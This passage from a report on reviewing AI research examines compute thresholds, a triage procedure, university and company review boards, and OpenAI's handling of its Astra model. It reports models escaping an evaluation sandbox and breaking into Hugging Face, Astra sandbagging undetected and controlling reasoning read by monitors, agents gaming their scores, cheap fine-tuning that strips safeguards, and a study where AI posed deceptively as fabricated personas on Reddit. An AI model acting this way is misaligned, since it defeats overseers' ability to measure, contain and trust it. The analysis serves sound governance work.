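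Suppose one team trains a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on 2 trillion tokens. That takes 6 × (7 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12), or about 8.4 × 10^22 operations, roughly 1/1,200 of California's threshold of 10^26. Another team fine-tunes a 70-billion-parameter open-weight model on 1 billion tokens. That takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^9, or about 4.2 × 10^20 operations, which is 1/200 of the first team's compute and about 1/240,000 of the threshold. At $2.50 an hour for an H100 chip running at full speed, training the smaller model would cost about $59,000 and fine-tuning the larger one about $300. Both would cost more in practice because real runs are slower.

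The $300 project may well deserve more attention, because the large model already has all the abilities its developer gave it, while the small model is trained from scratch and will probably be far less capable than frontier models. A billion tokens is plenty to remove the large model's safeguards or train it in a speciality. In 2023, researchers at Princeton and elsewhere undid the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's main models, by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples for less than 20 cents.

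Counting the original training as well doesn't help much. If the developer trained the 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, the fine-tuning increases the total by one part in 15,000, whether the team is teaching the model Welsh or teaching it never to refuse a request. The European one-third guideline for modified models wouldn't apply until the team had trained on about 5 trillion tokens.

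Developers can also get around a threshold without fine-tuning. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how governments might regulate AI models while they run, cites three other ways identified by Pistillo and Villalobos: reusing parts of existing models, expanding an existing model into a bigger one, and using much more computation on each answer. An ability that would take 10^26 operations of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that reasons at length or tries many answers. None of the legal thresholds the study compares counts this extra computation.

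*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) suggests halving the American and European thresholds for expanded models, to 5 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^24, assuming expansion saves 20% to 76% of the compute. This would narrow one gap, but the fine-tuning team's compute would still be less than 1/10,000 of the lower threshold.

Review boards can use compute as an initial filter, as *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) does. With it, they can identify projects that might produce a new frontier model from scratch and exempt most small models trained from scratch on ordinary data. They will need to revise any limit as training methods improve and the same compute produces more capable models. But low compute isn't enough to exempt a project that starts from somebody else's model, and compute doesn't indicate what a team will do with the result.

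### Reviewing what a team plans to do

A board can learn much of what a project's compute doesn't show by asking what the project does. Companies already consider activities to some extent. Anthropic's published risk reports must cover any internal model that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research, even if it never releases the model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. OpenAI also combines activity with capability by requiring its new monitoring for reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, but only for models at least as capable as one it calls Sol.

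A board's list of activities might include:

- letting an AI system choose and run AI experiments without a person approving each one;
- removing or weakening a model's safeguards;
- training or prompting a model to display a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computers or copying itself to new ones;
- letting an agent work unsupervised with access to the open internet, passwords or money.

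A rule about "automating AI research" would cover every student who uses a chatbot to debug a training script, so the first item depends on who approves the experiments. Even a carefully worded list works only if researchers describe their projects honestly, and it misses results that nobody expected. Requiring researchers to stop and return to the board, as the American policy on dangerous biology does, would cover some of those results.

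### A triage procedure

These triggers work better together. On a one-page form, the applicant would name the starting model, estimate the compute, tick any listed activities and report known test results. A member of the board's staff would then sort the project:

1. A project is exempt if it involves no listed activity and either uses a model with its safeguards intact or trains one from scratch with less than 10^23 operations. The team files the form and starts work.
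2. A project gets expedited review if it modifies a capable open-weight model, trains a new one with between 10^23 and 10^25 operations, or repeats a listed activity using methods and containment that the board has already approved. Two members with relevant expertise reply within a week, and either of them can send the project to the full board.
3. A project gets full review if it involves any other listed activity, if its training will exceed 10^25 operations, or if the work could push a model across a High or Critical threshold.

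An otherwise exempt project would go to expedited review if the team can't answer one of the questions or says it is trying to build AGI. The compute limits here are examples, and a board with more staff could set them lower.

Under these rules, a chatbot that sorts survey answers is exempt, and so is the 7-billion-parameter model. The 70-billion-parameter model gets expedited review if the team is teaching it Welsh, and full review if the team is training it to stop refusing requests. The project by the four researchers at a European university, whose agent rewrites its own training code, would also get full review.

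### The burden on harmless work

Most AI research is harmless, and the people who do it have good reason not to want another committee. Jordan warns that rigid procedures can limit researchers' freedom and add time and expense to their grants. Delay is especially damaging in AI, where open models can catch up with frontier models in a few months.

Triage removes most of this burden because full review takes far more time than the other levels. Suppose a university has 200 AI projects a year, of which 170 are exempt and take 15 minutes each, 25 get expedited review at three hours each, and five get full review at 30 hours each. The total is about 270 hours, compared with 6,000 if every project got full review. Moving another 20 projects from exempt to full review would add nearly 600 hours. The figures are invented, but they show why a board should be reluctant to lengthen its list.

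Another way to limit the burden is to excuse small organisations. Anthropic recommends that whoever decides which developers must submit risk analyses try to spare smaller ones unnecessary work. That is sensible for paperwork designed for a company with thousands of employees, but a small team can still do harm, as the $300 fine-tuning project shows. It is safer to exempt projects based on what they involve than on the size of the organisation.

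The procedure still relies on researchers to fill in the form correctly, and some won't. A board can check a random sample of exempt projects, which would also help it estimate how often the sorting goes wrong. This would take far less time than reading everything.

### Safety research that needs dangerous models

Some of the riskiest projects are meant to make AI safer. To find out whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, testers have to try to make it do so, often with some of its safeguards turned off. Other researchers train a model to deceive people to test whether their methods detect the deception.

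Exempting this work because the people doing it mean well would be a mistake. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the July attack began in an internal cybersecurity evaluation. The models were running with reduced safeguards when they got around their isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to target it.

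Banning such tests would be worse, since a board would then have no measured capabilities to base its decisions on. Yampolskiy and Fox's rule of weighing the risks of safety research against its benefits is reasonable, but a board also has to avoid making safety work slower than other work. Jordan's scheme would slow it in some cases. A team testing off switches on a mature AI system would need federal advice, while a company could run a first test of a new autonomous product, with no people involved, with only local approval.

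A board can review safety projects first without relaxing the containment rules. OpenAI did something similar in August 2026, when it began moving research into more secure computing environments and gave priority to safety and alignment work. Reviewers could ask whether the team could answer its research question with a weaker model or a harmless stand-in, such as a model trained to insert a code word instead of real sabotage. They should also ask who will hold copies of the altered model and when the team will delete them. A laboratory that runs the same test on every new model could get approval for the method once and then use expedited review, unless a new model is much more capable than the last.

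Some people also want boards to review experiments for possible harm to the AI, which was part of Yampolskiy and Fox's original case. Researchers might have to monitor a model for signs of distress, tell it afterwards about any deception, and perhaps let it refuse a small share of experiments. The right to refuse is the hardest to grant, because a model that was hiding something could refuse the experiments most likely to expose it. A question about distress and deception would add little to the form, though, and the answer needn't send an otherwise harmless project to the full board.

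## Reviewing a university project

Since 2020, some AI researchers at Stanford have had to explain how their work might harm society before they can collect their grants. The process, called the Ethics and Society Review, considers effects on people after the research is over, which IRBs are supposed to disregard under American law. It is probably the closest a university has come to the board that Yampolskiy and Fox proposed, though the review's founders were thinking mainly of bias, surveillance and lost jobs.

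### How Stanford's review works

The review's main partner is Stanford HAI, which gives grants to the university's researchers. Applicants attach a statement, usually about a page long for a small grant, to their proposal. For each risk, they describe what could go wrong, a principle that researchers in their field should follow to reduce it, and what they will do about it in this project. The instructions, *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*, give the example of a sensing algorithm that employers or authoritarian governments might use for surveillance. The principle is that control should rest with the people the algorithm monitors, and the researchers commit to running it on the user's own device and keeping the data there.

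Early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely, so Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, who set up the review, began requiring the principle and the commitment as well. They describe the review in *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2021).

The institute judges the proposals on academic merit and sends the panel only those it wants to fund. At least two professors read each proposal, one from roughly the same field and one from a different field. They write comments and score their concern from 1 to 5, but the researchers never see the score. The panel meets to discuss the proposals that worry it most, then clears each proposal or asks the team to reply. The first comments are anonymous because panellists are often criticising colleagues. The panel's chairs handle later correspondence. The exchange takes one to two weeks, according to Stanford's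 Ethics and Society Review.

The institute releases the money only when the process is complete. If the panel and the researchers can't agree, the institute's leaders decide. The panel can therefore delay a grant and advise against it, but can't refuse it. Researchers who lose the grant can still do the same project with other funding.

In one of the first year's cases, a team from medicine and electrical engineering wanted to measure people's stress at work with non-invasive sensors. Its statement acknowledged that oppressive employers or governments might misuse the technology, but promised only to take privacy seriously. The panel asked for specific design features. After meeting with one of the chairs, the team explained how it would protect its data and promised to describe the privacy features, and why they mattered, in every paper it published. The panel accepted this, though the papers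 would not bind an employer who bought a commercial version.

### The first year

The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year, six for large grants and 35 for small seed grants. It asked for a reply from all six large projects and from ten of the seed projects (29%), three of which went through more than one round. It eventually supported all 41, although at least one panellist had wanted to veto several.

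Bernstein and colleagues counted the issues that came up in the 35 seed proposals. These were the most common:

| Issue | Proposals where the researchers raised it | Proposals where the panel added it |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative data, participants or users | 18 | 6 |
| Matters for an IRB, such as participants' consent | 14 | 6 |
| Leaving affected people out of the design | 13 | 8 |
| Dual use | 10 | 8 |
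| Harm to society in general | 10 | 5 |
| Harm to particular groups | 7 | 11 |

The panel identified at least one issue that the researchers had missed in 26 of the 35 proposals, which is good evidence that a second reader helps. But none of the 14 categories in the full count covers an AI system escaping its developers' control. The closest is "tool or user error", which the panel added to four proposals. This gap is unsurprising for small academic projects in 2020, but it means the review's record is almost entirely about other kinds of harm.

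The most quoted result is that 58% of the researchers who answered a survey (15 of 26) said the review had influenced the design of their project. Five of the 15 only "somewhat" agreed. With so few answers, the 95% confidence interval runs from 37% to 77%. The share was higher among researchers whom the panel had asked to reply, at 67%, but that was only four people out of six.

Interviews with 16 of the researchers help clarify what "influenced" meant. Four could name something they had changed. One, an engineer working on buildings that respond to the people inside, had reorganised the project around privacy. Six others were at an early stage and expected the review to affect their plans later. Five reported no change, and the last had already collected the data the panel was asking about.

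Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in this evidence. They questioned people only after the review, so they don't know how much thought the researchers had given to ethics before it. Researchers on a third of the projects didn't answer the survey. A few of those interviewed had applied for the grant partly because they liked the idea of the review. The respondents may also have hoped for another grant from the same institute. Even if the 58% figure is accurate, it only shows that designs changed, because the evaluation had no comparison group and didn't measure whether the new designs did less harm.

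All 26 said they would go through it again, although about eight would do so only if they had to. More surprisingly, 20 agreed that the panel should be able to reject proposals. One doubtful medical researcher pointed out that an IRB would be in serious trouble if it kept approving experiments that turned out to be harmful, while Stanford's panel would not. This is a fair objection to letting any board stop projects without holding it accountable for the ones it approves.

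### The review since then

Stanford HAI (2024) told the National Science Foundation in a letter that the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million, by November 2024. Bias was an issue in 80% of the institute's projects and deliberate misuse in 61%. In the first year, the researchers or the panel had raised dual use in at most 18 of the 35 seed proposals, or 51%. Concern about misuse may have grown, though dual use and deliberate misuse are not quite the same category. The letter has no newer figures on whether the review changes anything.

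It describes a harder case than the stress sensors. A team building an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic realised, while filling in the statement, that somebody could use it to find poisons. The researchers offered to publicise the tool's intended uses and to monitor how people used it. The panel thought this was too little for a tool so attractive to malicious users. The team then consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate, and came back to the panel, which started work on a framework for misuse of AI in biomedicine. The review did what its founders hoped, but it also found a danger that nobody had a ready remedy for, which leaves a panel whose main tool is advice in a weak position.

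The review is still running. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* offers about 25 grants of up to $75,000, and applicants must include the one-page statement. The panel's recommendation is now one of the listed selection criteria. The round is worth less than $2 million, so a well-funded laboratory could easily do without it.

Bernstein and colleagues hoped other universities would copy the process and planned to share their forms, scoring guides and example cases. Few universities seem to have copied it. *Looking Beyond the IRB*, by Waeiss, Levi and colleagues (2025), most of them from the Stanford team, lists similar efforts by the European Research Council and NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, but by no other university. The council's version is stricter in one respect, because in complex cases the researchers' promises become part of the grant contract.

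The obstacle may be labour, since Waeiss and colleagues say that reviewing hundreds or thousands of proposals this way takes a lot of professors' time. They also say that a bigger system could decline into a checklist. They oppose giving the job to IRBs, which they consider overburdened, and argue that the main safeguard is a researcher who takes responsibility for the consequences. Relying on researchers in this way is sensible for bias, where persuading most of them removes most of the harm, but less reassuring for catastrophic risk, where one careless team could cause a disaster.

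### What other ethics committees do with AI

Most universities rely on their existing research ethics committees. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British organisation that studies the social effects of data and AI, examined these committees with the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. Its report, *Looking before we leap* (2022), concludes that many of them lack the expertise, training and resources to judge AI research. Times Higher Education's *Ethics committees ‘struggling to deal with’ AI research* explains that they still focus mostly on consent and privacy because they inherited their methods from medicine, where researchers deal directly with their subjects. When those methods don't fit, many committees rely on data protection law, but a project can comply with that law and still produce a dangerous system.

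The institute found two further problems that matter for AGI. Committees usually review a project once, at the start, but harm may become apparent only later. When several institutions work together, especially a university and a company, their committees can reach inconsistent decisions about the same project. The institute recommended review at several stages for risky work, statements about effects on society, and committees with a wider range of members.

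Company committees were harder to assess because they disclose little about how they work. A researcher can look up a university committee's rules and members, but outsiders often can't tell what a company committee reviewed, what it advised or whether the company followed the advice, so they can't learn from the committee's mistakes.

Oxford used the institute's report when it reconsidered its own system. *Ethics Review of AI research* (Kerasidou, Melham and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop in March 2024 at which researchers and committee members decided that AI didn't need a separate framework. Some of them worried that committees would treat every project involving AI as high-risk, even one that only used a model to turn findings into art. Oxford's central committee has since begun setting up a register of AI studies and a panel of AI specialists to advise the ordinary committees.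 It is also considering "rolling review" for projects that are likely to change, since a team may switch to a better AI technique between getting approval and starting work.

The workshop made less progress on societal effects. Kerasidou and colleagues suggest that funders and other bodies may be better placed to consider them, which would be roughly similar to Stanford's arrangement.

### Zurich: advice that nobody had to follow

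In April 2024 an ethics committee at the University of Zurich considered an application covering four studies of AI and political discussion. One was meant to test whether AI could change people's minds on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where nearly four million members post opinions and invite others to argue against them. The members would not know they were in an experiment.

The committee told the researchers that the study would be exceptionally challenging, and that they should justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. But its opinions were only recommendations, and the researchers remained responsible for the study.

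The team went ahead and ran the project from November 2024 to March 2025. Their accounts posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments, although the forum's rules required people to disclose AI-generated text. In some comments the AI posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For some replies, a second model first guessed the other person's age, sex, ethnicity and politics from earlier posts. According to the forum's moderators, the committee had considered arguments based on values, and the team switched to personalised arguments without consulting the committee again.

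The researchers told the moderators only afterwards, and the moderators told the members in April 2025. The researchers said that they had checked every comment for harm before posting it and that telling people in advance would have ruined the experiment. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. The university initially defended publication, saying the findings were important and the risks minimal, but the researchers decided not to publish after Reddit threatened legal action. The committee said it would be stricter in future and would consult online communities before similar studies.

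This committee had already identified most of what went wrong, so being better informed would not have helped it much. It needed an American IRB's authority to make its advice a condition of starting the project, and an IRB's rule that a changed method must come back for approval.

### Minnesota: approval after the fact

Those powers are useful only if a project reaches the board in time. In 2020, two computer scientists at the University of Minnesota tested whether somebody could slip security flaws into Linux, the open-source software that runs most of the world's servers. Volunteers and company employees maintain it by reviewing "patches", changes to the code that anyone can propose by email. The researchers used false names to send in a handful of patches, some of which deliberately introduced flaws. They planned to warn the maintainers before anybody added a flawed patch to the code.

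The researchers didn't apply to the university's IRB before starting, because they didn't think they were doing research on people. After other computer scientists criticised the study that autumn, the researchers asked the IRB for a ruling. It decided that the study was not human research, apparently accepting that the subject was the patching process and that the researchers had collected no personal information. The maintainers disagreed, because they had spent unpaid hours checking bad code submitted under invented identities.

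The researchers had sent the emails months earlier, so the IRB couldn't have stopped them. Its ruling also left it with no further authority over the project. In April 2021, after the same research group sent more poor patches, a senior Linux maintainer banned the whole university from contributing. The university suspended the research, and the researchers apologised and withdrew their paper. Linux developers rechecked more than 400 earlier contributions from Minnesota and concluded that reviewers had caught or ignored all the deliberately flawed patches.

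A flaw that reached a finished version of Linux could have exposed millions of computers, a much greater harm than the lost time. The IRB considered only whether the maintainers were human subjects. Even if it had decided they were, it would have protected the maintainers and not the owners of those computers.

### What a review for catastrophic risk would need

Stanford's process would have suited the Linux study better, since dual use is one of its standard topics. However, its instructions for applicants assign risks that arise during the research to the IRB and those that arise afterwards to the panel, and the IRB considers only risks to human subjects. If an agent broke out of its test environment during an experiment and attacked another organisation's computers, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026, neither body would be responsible for considering that risk. A review designed for AGI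 would have to start with the risks posed by the experiment itself.

It would also need different people. Stanford's first panel included anthropologists, historians and philosophers as well as computer scientists, a good mix for predicting how a tutoring system might affect poor pupils. Judging whether an agent can get out of a locked-down computer requires someone who has trained agents and a professional penetration tester. Few universities have such people to spare, so several could share a specialist panel like Oxford's.

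Reviewers shouldn't have to rely on the team's description of its model. They could ask for capability tests before the project starts, with the model given the same tools it will have during the project, because a model that can run programs and correct its own errors can do much more than one that only answers questions. Finding no dangerous capabilities wouldn't prove the model safe, since the testers may not have tried hard enough or the model may have deliberately underperformed.

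The model's files also need protection. The board would ask where the team keeps them, who can copy them and whether the team plans to publish them. The board can approve an experiment without approving the release of its result, a distinction that rarely comes up in Stanford's process.

Before the project starts, the team and the board should agree on what would make them stop it, because researchers in the middle of an exciting experiment are badly placed to judge whether a strange result is dangerous. The conditions should bind the researchers as university employees, so that a team can't avoid them by turning down the grant.

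### An invented case

The four European researchers' project, an agent that rewrites its own training code, is a good test because it would go to full review. Even if their university had set up a board with the additions above, the team's cloud credits would still buy 40,000 hours on an H100 chip.

The plan has two stages. In the first, the agent tries to improve a program that trains a separate, very small language model. It edits the program, runs it, checks the small model's score and keeps the changes that help. In the second stage, the agent edits the program that trains the agent itself. The team then uses the edited program to train a new version of the agent, which takes over the editing.

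Under Stanford's present rules, the team would write a page on how others might misuse self-improving agents, and the panel would probably ask for more detail. This board has more to ask:

| The board's question | The team's first answer | The board's condition |
|---|---|---|
| What can the agent already do? | It is an ordinary coding model | Before the first run, test it with all its tools on finding security flaws and copying itself to another machine |
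| What can it reach? | The internet, to download software | No network connection, a local copy of the software it needs, and no passwords on the machine |
| Could it raise its score by cheating? | The team would notice | Keep the scoring program and the logs on a machine that the agent can't alter |
| How much computing does it need? | All 40,000 hours | No more than 3,000 hours, with the limit set by the university's computing department |
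| What will the team publish? | Everything | Publish the findings, but hold back the agent's software until the board has seen the logs |
| When would the team stop? | If something looked worrying | Stop at any of three events agreed in advance |

The computing limit of 3,000 H100 hours is based on what the first stage needs. Each experiment in that stage trains a model with 150 million parameters on 3 billion tokens, which takes 6 × (1.5 × 10^8) × (3 × 10^9), or 2.7 × 10^18 operations. An H100 working at 40% of its full speed would finish in a little under two hours. The team wants 500 experiments, which would take about 940 hours, and running the agent on two chips for 30 days takes another 1,440. The first stage therefore needs about 2,400 hours, or $6,000 worth. Nearly all the rest was for the second stage. The limit leaves room for mistakes, but an agent that started training something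 bigger would soon run out of computing.

The first of the three events is any attempt by the agent to reach a network or find a password, even if it fails. The second is any attempt to change its own score or logs. The third is that the time needed to train the small model to its original score falls by more than half. A faster training program isn't dangerous in itself, but a gain that large would suggest that the agent is a much better researcher than the tests indicated. Any member of the team or the computing department can stop the work, but only the board can let it restart.

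One member thinks the conditions are excessive, because AI companies already do this kind of research with thousands of times as much computing power. The security specialist answers that a company's experiments don't make the university's own network any safer. Another member would refuse the whole project, since a better training program helps careless developers as much as careful ones. The majority accepts this but expects any gains at such a small scale to be modest and similar to what others already publish. The board records this expectation as a guess.

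The board approves the first stage for three months and refuses the second for now. The agent itself never changes in the first stage, so the initial tests remain informative. In the second stage, each version would help produce the next, so tests on the original would be less and less informative about the running version. The team may apply again with the logs from the first stage and a plan for testing every new version before allowing it to edit anything.

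## Reviewing a frontier model inside a company

The hypothetical university board refused to let an agent help train its own successor. AI companies do this kind of research with far more computing power, and the reviewers are the companies' own employees, executives and directors.

A company could review a model before training it, before its staff start using it (internal deployment) or before releasing it to customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. But the formal decision usually comes just before release, when the company has already paid to train the model and may have been using it for weeks. Reviewers then have test results, which a university board reading a proposal lacks, but they can no longer prevent the model from being created.

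### How a model gets through review at OpenAI

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, most of the reviewing is done by the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from different parts of the company. The chief executive, or someone they designate, appoints the members for one-year terms and picks the chair.

| Step | Who handles it | Force | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether the rules cover a model | The advisory group, in unclear cases | Decides | Usually before release, or earlier if OpenAI forecasts a severe risk |
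| Testing capabilities | Staff, sometimes with outside testers | Supplies evidence | Before release, and during development for some models |
| Judging whether the model has crossed a threshold | The advisory group | Advises | After the tests |
| Judging whether the safeguards are good enough | The advisory group | Advises | Before release at the High level; during development too at the Critical level |
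| Approving the release | The chief executive or a delegate | Decides | Before release |
| Reconsidering the decision | The board of directors, with its Safety and Security Committee | Can reverse it | When the directors choose to |

The testers try to find the most an attacker could get out of the model. They run it at its highest settings, with the best tools available and in a version that almost never refuses. The first tests are automatic, and each has a preset score at which the model may have crossed a threshold. The advisory group can then ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attack by human experts. OpenAI treats any one round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release.

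The group works from a capabilities report, which gives the test results, and a safeguards report. The safeguards report lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protection against each, the evidence that the protection works and the risk that remains. The group can recommend release or stronger safeguards, or ask for more evidence. Any employee can ask for a summary of the results and the recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information.

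OpenAI's chief executive can reject the safety experts' recommendation or decide without them, so they can't "filibuster" by withholding advice. They can only advise at the stage where Yampolskiy and Fox's board could refuse.

Nobody has to approve a training run simply because it is large. OpenAI's framework covers models that the company plans to release, and agents used only internally if they are a substantial advance on earlier ones. A model that reaches the Critical level, or looks likely to, needs safeguards during development, but somebody must first recognize that it has reached or is nearing that level.

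California requires OpenAI to follow its published safety framework, but the company has named a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, for that purpose. That document covers internal use in only "some cases", where a model might get around the people or systems overseeing it. It also provides for the advisory group's recommendations "as available and appropriate". Skipping the group might therefore violate the company's own rules but not the law.

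### Astra's 27 days

OpenAI's handling of Astra is an example of internal review under pressure. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded on 6 August 2026 that the model might be Critical for cybersecurity, and the next day it announced a pause in any internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules. On 28 August it restarted the large training run it had held back. It declared the safeguards sufficient on 1 September and released the model on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the pause.

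The Preparedness Framework called for OpenAI to halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Some training and testing continued under controls that the company was then introducing. Continuing was defensible if the new controls were good enough, but OpenAI both wrote the standard and judged whether it had met it.

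The evidence for release was mixed. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also ran a test based on the July attack on Hugging Face, giving each model a very hard task and a chance to break into nearby systems instead. Sol tried to break in during 56% of the tests, and Astra during none.

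However, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning, which the company's monitors read. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected. There is no formula for weighing these findings against a perfect score in a trap. The advisory group made a recommendation, and the company's leaders decided that the safeguards were sufficient.

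The thresholds also leave room for judgement. One test uses 41 real faults from OpenAI's own research experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra solved 32 of them (78%), and OpenAI still placed it below the High level for AI research. That may be right, since finding faults is only part of research, but OpenAI chose the passing score, and outsiders have no similar set of faults to check it against.

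Astra got a real review before internal deployment. OpenAI's staff couldn't use it widely as a coding agent until it had passed alignment tests and a period of restricted use. The company had also given its on-call staff the power to stop activity more quickly than any committee could. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false.

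### The Safety and Security Committee

The Safety and Security Committee, made up of directors, sits above the chief executive. When OpenAI created it in 2024, its members included the chief executive, Sam Altman, and several senior employees, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. They were to oversee decisions that they or their colleagues had made. Altman left the committee that September. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* describes the new version as an independent board committee chaired by Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon. The company's leaders would brief the committee on safety tests for major releases, and it could, with the full board, delay a release.

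That power depended on the company's promise until October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its commercial business and signed a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the main terms. The committee belongs to the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which appoints and removes every director of the commercial company. The committee can require changes to safety procedures and can halt a model's release. It can do so even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds, so it doesn't have to prove that anyone broke a rule.

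The memorandum has two weaknesses. First, it explicitly grants the power to halt only releases, but some of the danger arises before release. The Preparedness Framework also lets the board reverse other decisions, but OpenAI can rewrite the framework because it is the company's own policy. Second, the committee relies on the company's leaders for most of what it knows.

The foundation owns 26% of the commercial company, and many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". To reduce the overlap between the boards, Kolter serves only on the foundation's. So does Paul Christiano, a director since September 2026, who can attend the commercial board's meetings but not vote.

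### Anthropic's risk reports and its trust

Anthropic reviews its models partly on a schedule. Every few months it publishes a risk report, its main review document, which covers several models at once. The chief executive and the "responsible scaling officer", the executive in charge of the company's responsible scaling policy, normally approve the report.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rests its argument about misaligned models (those that pursue aims their makers didn't intend) on eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, and another is that severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely. The report lists ways the argument could fail, for instance if models recognise tests more often than the company believes. It covers unreleased models, describes a review before internal deployment and includes an assessment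 by Claude, Anthropic's own model. A model may well spot errors that people miss, but it is an odd choice to review a report on whether such models are trustworthy.

GovAI explains that Anthropic can state in a risk report that the risk from the whole industry is unacceptably high and still decide to proceed. If part of its reason is that the model adds little to the danger other companies have already created, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report, so either can veto it.

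Anthropic's trust is designed to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company, who appoint and remove four of its seven directors. Shareholders elect the other three in a general vote. Since April 2026 the trustees have also been able to request an outside review of a risk report and approve the choice of reviewers, and Anthropic must brief them regularly.

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The founders kept 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, so they control the election of three directors.

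On paper, the trust's four directors can outvote the founders' three, but the trustees can't order the company to stop a model. They would have to persuade or replace their directors, who would then have to overrule or dismiss the chief executive. That could take weeks, while a model can be released in an afternoon. It also isn't clear that a dangerous release has to go to the board. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen any explicit requirement for it in the company's prospectus. He also called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts" on their character. The founders helped choose the first trustees.

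A commenter on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, a forum post introducing the policy and the trust, doubted that the trust would be a meaningful check in practice. The commenter thought the law would let the directors put the public benefit first, even at great cost to shareholders, but worried that Anthropic's lawyers, whom directors tend to listen to, seemed to take a narrower view.

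The founders' control could help or hurt safety, because investors can't vote out a chief executive for delaying a profitable model or for being reckless. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November, 11 days after the listing, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Two days later Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version of its policy as the latest, so the pause seems to have been management's decision rather than the result of a new rule. It is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders can slow down when they want to, but whether the trust could force them to is untested.

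Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with about two pages of commentary from the trustees, so they do have a way to speak publicly. If they disagreed with management over a release, saying so plainly there might have more effect than their formal powers, though an annual report would be a slow way to do it.

### The other developers

Google DeepMind tests its models against warning levels set below its capability thresholds. If a model reaches a threshold, staff write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and one of Google's governance bodies must find it adequate before general release. Since 2025 the company has extended this requirement to large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research. The governance bodies include an AGI Safety Council led by Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder. They can refuse approval, which makes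 them stronger than OpenAI's advisory group, but their members are Google executives and employees.

The remaining companies' published frameworks, all from 2025, describe simpler arrangements:

| Company | Who advises | Who decides | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Research and product teams, with other reviewers if needed | A group of senior leaders | Before release, though Meta promises to stop developing a model that would uniquely enable a catastrophe if it can't reduce the risk |
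| Microsoft | Staff, who write a recommendation | The executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | Before deployment |
| xAI, now SpaceX's AI division | Staff responsible for particular risks | Management, using numerical limits | Before release |

xAI's limits are the easiest to check. One is that a model should answer fewer than one in 20 requests for certain dangerous information. An outsider who had the test questions could repeat the measurement, which isn't true of a judgement that risk is "acceptable". But a model could pass while having a dangerous ability that no question covers, and a good committee has some chance of noticing that.

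In all these companies, the person or group that can approve a release works for the company. None of the companies has to ask a committee's permission before every large training run.

### Choices in designing a board

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) breaks the task into five choices: responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision rules and resources.

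Schuett and colleagues list six possible responsibilities, and a board could have several. It could advise the directors on strategy, which would let it question a research programme or a military partnership years before there is a model to review. It could oversee releases and publications, which would involve it when the company decides whether to release a model or publish research. They compare this role to an IRB that considers safety in general and not only the protection of human subjects. A board could also help with risk assessments, which would add a layer of defence, although other teams may become less thorough if they expect the board to catch their mistakes.

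The other three are less direct. Reviewing how the company manages risk is most valuable where no internal audit department already does this, but it takes time that part-time members may not have. Interpreting the company's ethical principles could affect many decisions if the interpretations are binding and the principles are public. Finally, a board could hear from whistleblowers, such as an engineer whose manager wants to release a model with a serious flaw. This works only if employees trust the board more than they trust their managers.

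Each of the remaining choices involves a trade-off:

| Choice | One option | What speaks for it | The alternative | What speaks for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal structure | A separate organisation under contract | The company can't easily dismiss or reorganise it | A committee inside the company | It gets secrets and early warnings more easily |
| Membership | Outsiders | They don't depend on the company for a career | Employees | They know the models and can attend at short notice |
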